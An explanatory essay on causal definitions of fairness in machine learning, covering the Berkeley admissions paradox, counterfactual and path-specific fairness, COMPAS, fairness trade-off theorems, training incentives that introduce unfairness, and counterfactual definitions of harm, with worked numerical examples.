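An overseer can stop an unfair system only after recognising that it is unfair, and simple statistics can mislead them. Suppose a college has two departments, which admit 60% and 20% of their applicants regardless of gender. 80% of the men and 20% of the women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second. The college therefore admits 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52% of men and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28% of women, although each department admits men and women at the same rate.

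*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, and some comparisons slightly favoured women. More women had applied to departments with few places per applicant.

### Splitting the effect of gender

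Chiappa and Isaac (2019) draw this kind of case as a causal Bayesian network in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*. Gender affects admission both directly and through department choice, and qualifications also affect admission. The direct arrow from gender to admission means that a department might treat equally qualified applicants differently because of their gender. The college above has no such arrow if the men and women applying to each department are equally qualified. If the women were better qualified, equal admission rates would conceal discrimination against them.

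Let R(g, h) be the admission rate if departments treated all applicants as gender g, while applicants chose departments the way gender h does. This is a nested counterfactual, like the one for the lawn. Compared with being a man, being a woman has three effects:

- The total effect is R(woman, woman) − R(man, man) = 0.28 − 0.52 = −0.24.
- The direct effect is R(woman, man) − R(man, man) = 0.52 − 0.52 = 0.
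- The indirect effect is R(man, woman) − R(man, man) = 0.28 − 0.52 = −0.24.

A second college shows the opposite problem. 80% of women and 20% of men apply to the easier department, which admits 60% of men and 32% of women. The harder department admits 20% of men and 12% of women. The college therefore admits 28% of each group, so the total effect is zero. But the direct effect is 0.16 − 0.28 = −0.12, because 16% of women would be admitted if they chose departments the way men do.

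The indirect effect at this college is 0.52 − 0.28 = +0.24. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total because choosing the easier department raises a man's chance of admission by 40 percentage points and a woman's by only 20. Measured at women's own admission rates, the benefit of women's choices is 0.12, which cancels the direct effect.

### Is department choice a fair path?

The whole gap at the first college comes from department choice, so whether it is unfair depends on how we judge that path. Chiappa and Isaac's *Causal Bayesian Networks* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, describes three possibilities. If women freely prefer the more selective department, the path may be fair. If historical or cultural pressure steers them there, the arrow from gender to department is unfair. If the college sets a low admission rate in a department because women choose it,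 the arrow from department to admission is partly unfair, even though the women chose freely.

All three stories fit the same admission figures. The answer may also depend on whose responsibility is at issue, since a college could be blameless for pressures that society should remedy. The diagram lets us state this disagreement precisely, but settling it requires ethical argument and evidence about why people apply where they do.

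A decision can be associated with a sensitive attribute without being affected by it. Suppose education affects both religious belief and hiring, and an employer looks only at education. Hiring rates will differ between religions, but Chiappa and Isaac don't count this as unfair because religion has no effect on hiring. If religious belief instead affected people's access to education, the same hiring figures could result from an unfair path. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that no criterion based only on the joint statistics can always detect discrimination that runs along an unjustified path.

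### Which statistics to equalise

Researchers often test a predictor for fairness by comparing groups. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions. Other tests require equal error rates, or calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to. Chiappa and Isaac argue that the right test depends on which causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the outcome are fair. Statistical parity suits a case where all of them are unfair. Equal error rates and calibration make sense only if all of them are fair, because a perfect predictor of past decisions passes both tests while reproducing any discrimination in those decisions.

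They apply this to COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. The manufacturer replied that the scores were calibrated.

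Both sides could be right about the figures, because an imperfect predictor can't both have equal error rates and be calibrated when the groups reoffend at different rates. In these data, 52% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose the tool flagged 70% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups. Then about 72% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with about 60% of flagged white defendants.

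Chiappa and Isaac think neither test was appropriate. The records show arrests or convictions, and police patrol some neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white ones, far more heavily than others. Race can therefore affect recorded reoffending through policing, and both tests treat that influence as legitimate. Recorded reoffending is a poor proxy for actual reoffending, just as cost was a poor proxy for need in the hospital example.

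### Had the applicant been a man

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a standard for individuals. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have had the same probabilities had they belonged to a different group. Formally,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X=x, A=a)

for every y and a′, where A is the sensitive attribute, X is everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction they would have received with A set to a′. Anything that A affects may change as well.

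The first college fails this test. Women who applied to the harder department had a 20% chance of admission. Since 80% of women apply there but only 20% of men do, at least three-quarters of these women would have applied to the easier department had they been men. Their average chance would then have been between 50% and 60%. The exact figure depends on a counterfactual that can't be determined from any data. The college would pass if both departments admitted 40% of applicants, or if it ignored department and decided by qualifications alone.

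Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect. Working out those variables can require the attribute itself. In one of their examples, a car insurer can't observe how aggressively people drive, but aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also like red cars, though they have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by colour alone, it overcharges people of that race. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 1 if they belong to this group. The insurer can then recover aggression by subtracting 1 for members of the group, which requires knowing their race.

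They also tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam, race and sex. They believed that race and sex affected the earlier grades and exam scores, so a fair predictor could not use any of the four inputs directly. One of their fair predictors estimates each student's earlier grades and exam score from race and sex alone, then uses only the amounts by which the student did better or worse. Another estimates an unobserved variable that they call knowledge.

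| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Everything except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Fair, using the differences from expected scores | 0.918 |
| Fair, using estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The loss of accuracy is small, but the fairness of the last two predictors depends on the assumed causal model. The researchers checked the first two for unfairness by simulating students from that model and changing their race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the one that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference because, in the model, sex had only a weak effect on scores.

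Kusner and colleagues argue that it is not enough for gender to have no effect on average, because an average of zero could conceal strong discrimination against half of the applicants and in favour of the other half. The second college has a total effect of zero and still fails their test. Equal rates between groups therefore do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. The two requirements coincide in some models, such as those where the person's record determines every hidden variable that the predictor uses. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the broader claim that they are the same requirement.

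### Proxies and chosen paths

Counterfactual fairness is strict, because it rules out any influence of gender, including through choices that applicants made freely. Kilbertus and colleagues offer two more selective criteria. The stricter one treats every path from the sensitive attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, which the attribute affects in a way we accept. The more lenient one accepts every path except those through a *proxy*, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home.

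A predictor R has no proxy discrimination if P(R | do(P=p)) is the same for every value p of the proxy P. Meeting this condition may require the predictor to use the proxy. Suppose teachers take 2 points off the grades of students with women's names. Removing names from the applications leaves the lower grades in place, but a predictor that adds 2 points to the grade of anyone with a woman's name cancels the effect. Its predictions may still depend on gender through other paths, such as subject choice at school, which a lenient analyst would allow.

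The term "proxy discrimination" has other meanings too. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that there is no single clear definition.

Path-specific fairness lets the modeller judge each path separately. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, state the condition as

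E[D with A set to a′ along the unfair paths | W] = E[D | W]

where D is the decision and W is the information used to group similar people. The direct path need not be the unfair one. An admissions committee might consider race directly as part of an affirmative action policy, yet want to exclude the influence of race through a culturally biased test.

Chiappa and Isaac show how to apply the idea to one person. Suppose that a college rejects a woman with a test score of 70, that bias in the test lowers women's scores by 5 points, and that gender's influence on her choice of department was fair. To judge whether the decision was unfair, we ask whether the college would have admitted a man who applied to the same department with a score of 75. The method keeps variables that gender affects fairly and corrects those that it affects unfairly.

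The standards disagree about the two colleges:

| Standard | First college | Second college |
|---|---|---|
| Equal admission rates | Unfair | Fair |
| Counterfactual fairness | Unfair | Unfair |
| No unresolved path, if department is resolving | Fair | Unfair |
| No proxy discrimination, if department is a proxy | Unfair | Unfair |
| Path-specific fairness, if only the direct path is unfair | Fair | Unfair |

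People disagree about the first college mainly because they label department choice differently, and less because of the mathematics. Kusner and colleagues discuss a version of the Berkeley case and judge the gap acceptable if applicants control which course they choose. They supply a path-dependent version of their definition that allows the gap in that case.

### Can race or gender be a cause?

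These definitions all treat race or gender as a variable that someone could change while leaving other things alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and gender are not variables of this kind. Having a child is part of what being a parent means, not a cause of it. In the same way, they argue, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of sex as a social status.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute modularity, the assumption that each causal mechanism in a diagram can change without changing the others. To calculate the direct effect at the first college, we had to imagine departments treating applicants as women while the applicants chose departments as men do. If women's association with certain subjects is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, removing the association changes the category itself, and the calculation no longer isolates the effect of being a woman in the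 sense that matters for discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest instead drawing diagrams of what makes up a social group, so that people can debate which treatment of that group is wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that nobody can evaluate "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" without first saying what race is. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If history and power relations create racial categories, it is doubtful that one person's race can change while the rest of their life stays the same. They think a counterfactual test may therefore have to treat race as a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They also ask which other facts about Nora should stay the same. She might get one decision if she kept her own schooling and neighbourhood, and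 a different one if she had those typical of a white applicant.

Kusner and colleagues had already defended race and sex as causes. They say that changing someone's race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, an experimenter can change the race that an employer perceives by putting different names on otherwise identical job applications. Nilforoshan and colleagues also mention perceived race as a way to avoid some of the difficulties. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies for much the same reason.

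Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perception because people don't agree on what race is and so have no single perception of it. This is a fair objection to treating a name experiment as a measure of the effect of race in general. But even without a theory of race, the experiment can show that a particular employer rejects the same application more often under one name than another.

The experiment measures only the direct path. At the first college, changing the name on an application would change nothing, since each department treats men and women alike. The experiment can't detect whether social pressure affected which department someone applied to, or whether poor schools lowered their test scores. The reply works for claims about how a decision-maker responds to a signal. But counterfactual fairness also depends on what happened to people before they applied, and the objections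 still largely hold there.

Signals are easier to test when the decision-maker is a language model, because it can judge the same file twice. The MONA paper did this by swapping the nationalities on loan applications. The result is good evidence that nationality affected decisions in one artificial task, where the data made nationality unusually informative, but not of how common such effects are.

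*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the diagrams more modestly, arguing that they make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart also want those assumptions stated, and list questions to answer before using a counterfactual, such as whose account of race the modeller has adopted and what the variable leaves out. A diagram does not answer these questions, but critics can dispute particular arrows in it.

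### Can a fair policy be worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even if the causal model is correct. They consider a college with a limited number of places and a group of decision-makers who all value both graduates and diversity, though they may disagree about how much diversity matters. Each one's utility for admitting an applicant with record x is

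P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the under-represented group, otherwise 0)

where λ is zero or more and differs between decision-makers. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if all of them prefer some other policy that fits the same number of places.

In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which affected preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and scores. The researchers calculated the best policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. For every definition, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. Under counterfactual fairness, the college's best policy was to admit everyone with the same probability. The same was true under path-specific fairness, even though it excluded only the path from race through opportunities directly to scores and allowed the path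 through preparation.

The lottery follows from an averaging argument. Suppose the applicant with the highest chance of admission under a fair policy has an 80% chance. Fairness requires that the people this applicant might have been, had their race been different, also have an average chance of 80%. Since nobody has a higher chance, each of those possible people must have exactly 80%. If a change of race could have led to any test score, those possible people include everyone in the other group. The same averaging then gives everyone in the applicant's own group an 80% chance too.

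The lottery can admit fewer disadvantaged students and produce fewer graduates than another policy would. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for 100 places. The advantaged group has 60 high scorers and the disadvantaged group has 40. High scorers graduate 90% of the time and low scorers 50%. On average, a lottery admits 50 people from each group, and 70 of the 100 graduate. The college could instead admit 45 high scorers from the advantaged group, and all 40 high scorers and 15 low scorers from the disadvantaged group. This would give it 55 students from the disadvantaged group and an average of 84 graduates.

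The lottery result has exceptions. If race changed every applicant's score by the same amount, the college could set a different threshold for each group and still be fair. The law-school predictor based on differences from expected scores relies on this assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. The college could also avoid a pure lottery by considering a variable that race doesn't affect, such as age, but it could then select only by age.

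Their more general theorem covers path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) and two definitions based on what would happen if the college admitted someone. One of these, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. An efficient policy sets a threshold for each group and admits everyone above it. If admission rates must be equal among applicants who would graduate, choosing one group's threshold determines the others, and the number of places then determines them all. With those thresholds, the rates among applicants who would not graduate would be equal only by coincidence.

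The theorem holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants, meaning that a distribution drawn at random from a smooth range would have zero probability of being an exception. It assumes that applicants' utilities vary continuously, so that no large group has exactly the same value. It also assumes that the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. The theorem does not always apply to a weaker definition, which requires only that rejected applicants in each group would have graduated at equal rates, but it does apply in the college example.

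This is a serious objection to imposing a causal definition as a fixed rule, but the theorem does not establish how large the loss is, and it could be tiny for some distributions. The problem is also not unique to causal definitions, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, which compares error rates without counterfactuals.

A defender can also reject the theorem's list of goals, which includes only who gets in and who graduates. In the small example, the better policy turns away 15 high scorers from the advantaged group and admits 15 low scorers from the other group. Someone who thinks it wrong to decide by race may accept fewer graduates to avoid this. Kusner and colleagues accepted in 2017 that fairness reduces accuracy somewhat in an unfair world. This defence is less convincing for the lottery, which ignores preparation and which few people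 would consider a fair way to fill a college.

Kusner and colleagues also suggest that fair decisions may bring benefits later. If a bank lends equally to businesses owned by women, some may fail because prejudiced customers avoid them, but those that succeed could weaken that prejudice. The admissions model can't capture such gains because it considers a single round of decisions and leaves out students' effects on one another. Kusner and colleagues give no data on the size of these gains.

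Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid these costs. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) uses a causal approach to change the data before training. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend dropping the constraint, including diversity directly in the utility, and choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. The college would still need a causal model, because it has to estimate who would graduate if admitted, including applicants like those it has always rejected.

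## How can training make a predictor unfair?

A college that trains a system to predict applicants' grades usually rewards only accuracy and imposes no fairness constraint. The system may treat people unfairly because it learned badly, in which case more data or better training could help. But the most accurate predictor may itself be unfair. Training for accuracy then rewards the unfairness, and better training won't remove it.

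### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical university that predicts new students' grades from their gender and high school. The diagram contains the path

race → high school → quality of education → grade → accuracy

It also has information links from gender and high school to the predicted grade, which affects accuracy too. Gender has no effect on grades, and the system doesn't observe race. Gender and race both have a directed path to the prediction, so a predictor could be counterfactually unfair with respect to either, but training rewards unfairness only with respect to race.

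Suppose students average a grade of 80 at school A and 60 at school B, with a typical deviation of 10 within each school. Half of the students are white and half are Black. Three-quarters of the white students went to school A, compared with a quarter of the Black students. Under squared error, the best predictions are 80 for school A and 60 for school B, which average 75 for white students and 65 for Black students. A Black student from school B who would have gone to school A had they been white gets a prediction 20 points lower because of race. Every optimal predictor makes these predictions, because there is only one best prediction for each school.

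A predictor that added 5 points for men would also be unfair, but it would be less accurate. If half of the students are men, its average squared error would be 112.5 instead of 100.

The response-incentive test gives the same results without using the numbers. Given the high school, gender provides no further information about the grade, so the test deletes the link from gender to the prediction. It keeps the link from high school, so the path race → high school → predicted grade remains.

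### Why the two ideas coincide

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. This is not obvious, because counterfactual fairness compares probabilities, while a policy responds to an attribute if changing it would alter even one decision. Suppose admitting and rejecting are equally good, and a college tosses a fair coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. Everyone has a 50% chance of admission, so the policy is counterfactually fair, but it still responds to gender, because changing an applicant's gender would change the decision for any given toss.

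The proof shows that some optimal policy is fair exactly when some optimal policy doesn't respond to the attribute. One direction is easy. If changing the attribute never changes a policy's decision, it doesn't change the probabilities either, so the policy is fair.

For the other direction, we start with an optimal policy that is fair but may involve chance. We list the possible decisions in a fixed order and define a new policy that, given the same observations, always makes the first decision on the list that the old policy sometimes makes. The new policy is also optimal, because an optimal policy never gives any probability to a decision that is worse than another available decision. Since the old policy is fair, changing the attribute doesn't change which decisions it sometimes makes. The first of these on the list therefore stays the same, so the new policy doesn't respond to the attribute.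 In the coin example, if "admit" comes first on the list, the new policy admits everyone.

This theorem lets researchers look for unfairness in a training set-up before training a system. As with the other tests, however, the graph can only rule out an incentive.

### Taking the high school away

The university can remove the incentive, though not the inequality between the schools, by dropping the high school from the system's inputs. The best prediction is then 70 for everyone, whatever their race or gender. But the average squared error doubles from 100 to 200, so the typical error rises from 10 points to about 14. The predictions are on average 10 points too low for students from school A and 10 points too high for students from school B.

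Value of information gives the opposite verdict on both versions of the system:

| Inputs | Squared error | Squared error if race is added | Value of information for race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | 100 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Gender only | 200 | 175 | Yes | No |

If a system's inputs include a student's high school, adding race does not improve its predictions, because race affects grades only through the school. Without the high school, race helps predict grades, and a system with race as an input would predict 75 for white students and 65 for Black students. Value of information is therefore a poor test of whether the present system is unfair, but it is useful for identifying what could go wrong later. If the university adds home addresses to the inputs, and these are correlated with race, retraining the system may bring the gap back.

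In 2019, Everitt and colleagues proposed value of information as a test for disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute. They compare two universities that both consider which department an applicant chose, one to fill its places and the other to skew its intake by gender. At both, gender affects admission through the choice of department, but knowing an applicant's gender would help only the second achieve its aim. The test requires knowing the decision-maker's aim, which outsiders may not know in a university's case, but engineers know what they train a system to maximise.

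Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests, so that an attribute raises concern only if it has both a response incentive and value of information. Their example is a system that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen, so race has a response incentive without value of information. Age affects accidents, but nothing the system observes depends on it, so it has value of information without a response incentive. Marital status affects neither accidents nor records, so it has neither. None of the three attributes therefore raises concern under the combined test.

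The combined test is too lenient. The system would rate some drivers as riskier because their race affected where they live, even though they have no more accidents than anyone else. Race has no value of information only because the address already contains everything about race that helps predict the records. The test would also approve the original grade predictor for the same reason.

### Fair labels, unfair predictions

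The grade predictor's 10-point gap between white and Black students matches the gap in their actual grades. Training can also produce a gap that is larger than the one in the labels, or one where the labels have none. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness. They measure it by

|E[Ŷ | A=a₁] − E[Ŷ | A=a₀]| − |E[Y | A=a₁] − E[Y | A=a₀]|

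where Y is the label, Ŷ is the prediction, and a₀ and a₁ are two groups. The outer bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. The result is positive if the gap between the groups' average predictions is larger than the gap between their average labels.

Suppose a company wants to predict who will succeed in a job. Group 0 and group 1 are equally large, and half of each would succeed. The company has a database with an entry for everyone in group 0 who would succeed, and it is blank for everyone else. A blank therefore means that someone in group 0 would fail, but it gives no information about whether someone in group 1 would succeed.

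A predictor whose only input is the database can't make this distinction. Three-quarters of applicants have a blank, and a third of these applicants would succeed, so under squared error it predicts 1 for an entry and 1/3 for a blank. The average prediction is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 for group 0 and 1/3 for group 1. The average label is the same in both groups, so the introduced gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

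| What the predictor sees | Entry | Blank, group 0 | Blank, group 1 | Average, group 0 | Average, group 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database only | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Database and group | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Adding group membership removes the gap and makes the predictions more accurate. But a member of group 1 who would succeed still gets only 1/2, while an equally able member of group 0 gets 1. The second predictor is also counterfactually unfair, because a successful member of group 0 would have had no entry and would have received half the score if they had belonged to group 1. The only counterfactually fair predictors here give everyone the same score, and the best of these is the least accurate predictor in the table.

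Medical records can have a similar flaw. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a predictor of colorectal cancer risk that uses patients' reported family history of the disease. The quality of this information varied by race. Adding race to the predictor improved its performance and increased the share of Black participants among those it rated high-risk.

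### When adding the attribute works

Ashurst and colleagues prove that the remedy works for any loss function under which the best prediction is the average label given the inputs. Squared error is one, and so is cross-entropy, a common loss for predicted probabilities. For an optimal predictor, the proof is one line:

E[Ŷ | a] = E[ E[Y | inputs] | a ] = E[ E[Y | inputs, a] | a ] = E[Y | a]

The first step holds because the prediction is the average label given the inputs. The second holds if the attribute a is one of the inputs, or if it gives no information about the label beyond what they give. The last step averages over everyone in the group. So each group's average prediction equals its average label, and training introduces no gap.

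Under these losses, there is therefore an incentive to introduce a gap only if the attribute is missing from the inputs and has value of information. In the job example, the graph contains success → database ← group. Observing the database opens this collider, so group membership helps predict success. In the original grade predictor, race has no value of information, and training reproduces the gap in grades without enlarging it.

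Other losses can introduce a gap even when the attribute has no value of information. This is possible in any graph where an input requisite for the prediction is d-connected to the attribute. In an example by Ashurst and colleagues, 80% of the men applying for a job have degrees in mathematics and 20% in statistics, and for women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than women's. Under squared error, the predictions are 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap stays the same. Under zero-one loss, which counts only whether a yes-or-no prediction is right, the best predictor predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap grows to 60 points, and adding gender to the inputs doesn't change it.

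This matters because many systems make yes-or-no decisions. If a company trains a model with squared error to predict probabilities and then hires everyone above 0.5, the result is the same as under zero-one loss. Accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their prediction would keep the group averages equal, but few employers would want to hire by lottery. Squared error is a better remedy when the prediction is itself the outcome, such as the amount an insurer pays out.

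Ashurst and colleagues give another example in which equal averages hide losses for some people. A music school uses an early test to predict a final one. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude, and 95% of these students pass the final test, compared with 5% of the rest. The early test is biased: all the high-aptitude men pass it, but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Students with low aptitude pass it 5% of the time. Under squared error, the best predictions are:

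| Early test | Gender not used | Men, gender used | Women, gender used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.136 |

The paper prints 0.01 for men who fail, but its probabilities imply 0.05. Using gender removes a gap of 0.04 between men's and women's average predictions. Women who failed the early test get higher predictions, but women who passed it get slightly lower ones, because a pass is weaker evidence of aptitude for women. If the school admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5, using gender doesn't change who gets in, and the school still admits 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women.

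To find out how often such incentives arise, the researchers generated random models with six variables whose graphs allowed an introduced gap. The gap exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models under zero-one loss, and in 16% under losses such as squared error, for which the graph has to meet the stricter condition. Real data are not random in this way, so these figures show only that the incentive isn't a rare exception.

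### When the labels are unfair

The remedy makes the predictions match the labels, so it is only as fair as the labels. Suppose reviewers score job applications, and degrees in mathematics and statistics are each worth 5 points. The reviewers unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. Ashurst and colleagues show that a system trained to predict these scores from the degree alone gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4.

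The overall gap between men and women has fallen from 2 points to 0.72, so by the measure above, training has reduced unfairness. But the system now penalises statistics degrees for being popular with women, which the reviewers never did. An auditor who considers degrees a fair basis for hiring could wrongly approve the path gender → degree → score. The researchers therefore also compare path-specific effects. The effect of gender through degree is 0 in the labels and 0.72 in the predictions.

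If the company added gender to the inputs, the penalty on statistics would disappear, but the system would copy the reviewers' bias exactly, giving every man a 6 and every woman a 4. Preventing gender from affecting the score directly isn't enough either, because the bias can move to the path through degree.

Adjusting for race can also do harm in medicine. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, one formula raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16%, based on a conjecture about muscle mass. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. The theorem doesn't support such a correction, because it assumes the predictor makes the best possible use of the attribute.

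### Rules against using the attribute

Many developers leave sensitive attributes out, sometimes for legal reasons. *Fairness through unawareness* is the idea that a system is fair if it doesn't use them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this as generally insufficient, because other inputs, such as location, can stand in for the missing attribute. The job example raises a different objection, because the database-only predictor doesn't use the sensitive attribute, and its gap exists because it can't interpret a blank differently for each group without it.

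A stricter approach, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression, also removes inputs that are highly correlated with the attribute. Removing the high school from the grade predictor is an example. In the job example, suppression would mean ignoring the database. This would close the gap but leave the company with no way to tell applicants apart.

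The rule does ensure that people with identical records get the same score. With group membership as an input, two people with blank records get scores of 0 and 1/2 because they belong to different groups. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the same dispute in medicine. Critics of using race object to judging individuals by their group's averages, and some institutions have removed race from their algorithms. Others fear that leaving race out makes predictions less accurate and especially harms minority patients.

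Better data can sometimes make the choice unnecessary. If the company's database also had an entry for everyone in group 1 who would succeed, the predictor would be right every time without knowing anyone's group.

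## How do causal models define harm, intention and deception?

Counterfactual fairness compares the decision someone received with the one they would have received as a member of another group. Researchers have defined harm, intention and deception through similar comparisons. A treatment harms a patient who would have done better without it. A system intends an outcome if another action would have served its goals just as well had the outcome been guaranteed. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false.

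### Harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that doctors can't foresee. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a system that maximises average survival would rank them equally.

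Richens and colleagues say that doctors favour treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it. If allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to recover on their own, such deaths occur in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients.

The definition of harm captures this difference. For an action a with outcome y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y(ā)=y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

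where ā is a default action chosen for comparison, Y(ā) is the outcome it would have had, the sum runs over the possible values y* of that outcome, and U is the utility of the person affected. The maximum ensures that only cases where the person would have been better off count. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

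The formula for benefit is the same, with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. The gain is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm if the extra benefit is even slightly larger. If treatment 2 cured 81% of patients, the system would choose it, although it would kill 9.5% of patients who would have recovered without treatment.

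Their remedy is to maximise U − λh, where λ is the weight on avoiding harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Suppose Alice's investment will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return never makes the trade, because for any multiple, resizing or cancelling the investment scores better. The variance penalty counts the market's swings as if the assistant had caused them. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is about 12 or more, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

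Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on actual outcomes can avoid needless harm in every environment. The proof uses pairs of environments that have identical outcome statistics but different counterfactuals, like the two sprinkler models, so the more harmful action in one environment can be the less harmful action in the other. An objective based only on outcomes ranks the actions the same way in both, so its ranking is wrong in at least one. The theorem doesn't establish how often such environments occur. A harm-averse system can't use outcome data to distinguish them either, so it has to get the right causal model from another source.

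They applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model for symptoms that researchers had already fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below 19.3 mg could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's effect. These figures leave out side effects, because utility was measured only by the reduction in symptoms. They also depend on how the model carries a patient's random variation over to the imagined dose of zero, which can't be checked using the trials.

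### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

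Here, an action "caused" an outcome only if the outcome would change under the alternative action, though the analyst may hold some other variables at their actual values. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by a simple comparison Alice did him no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not taken them, so Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues get the same answer from a path-specific version of their formula, which ignores the theft's effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this version has no principled rule for choosing the paths.

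The default level separates harm from a failure to help. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than if the diner had left one. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but not in European countries where they can't, even though the causal model is the same in both places.

They also distinguish harm from *strict harm*, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. The car's driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence and injures him. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob claims that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the harm was strict. The definition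 shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

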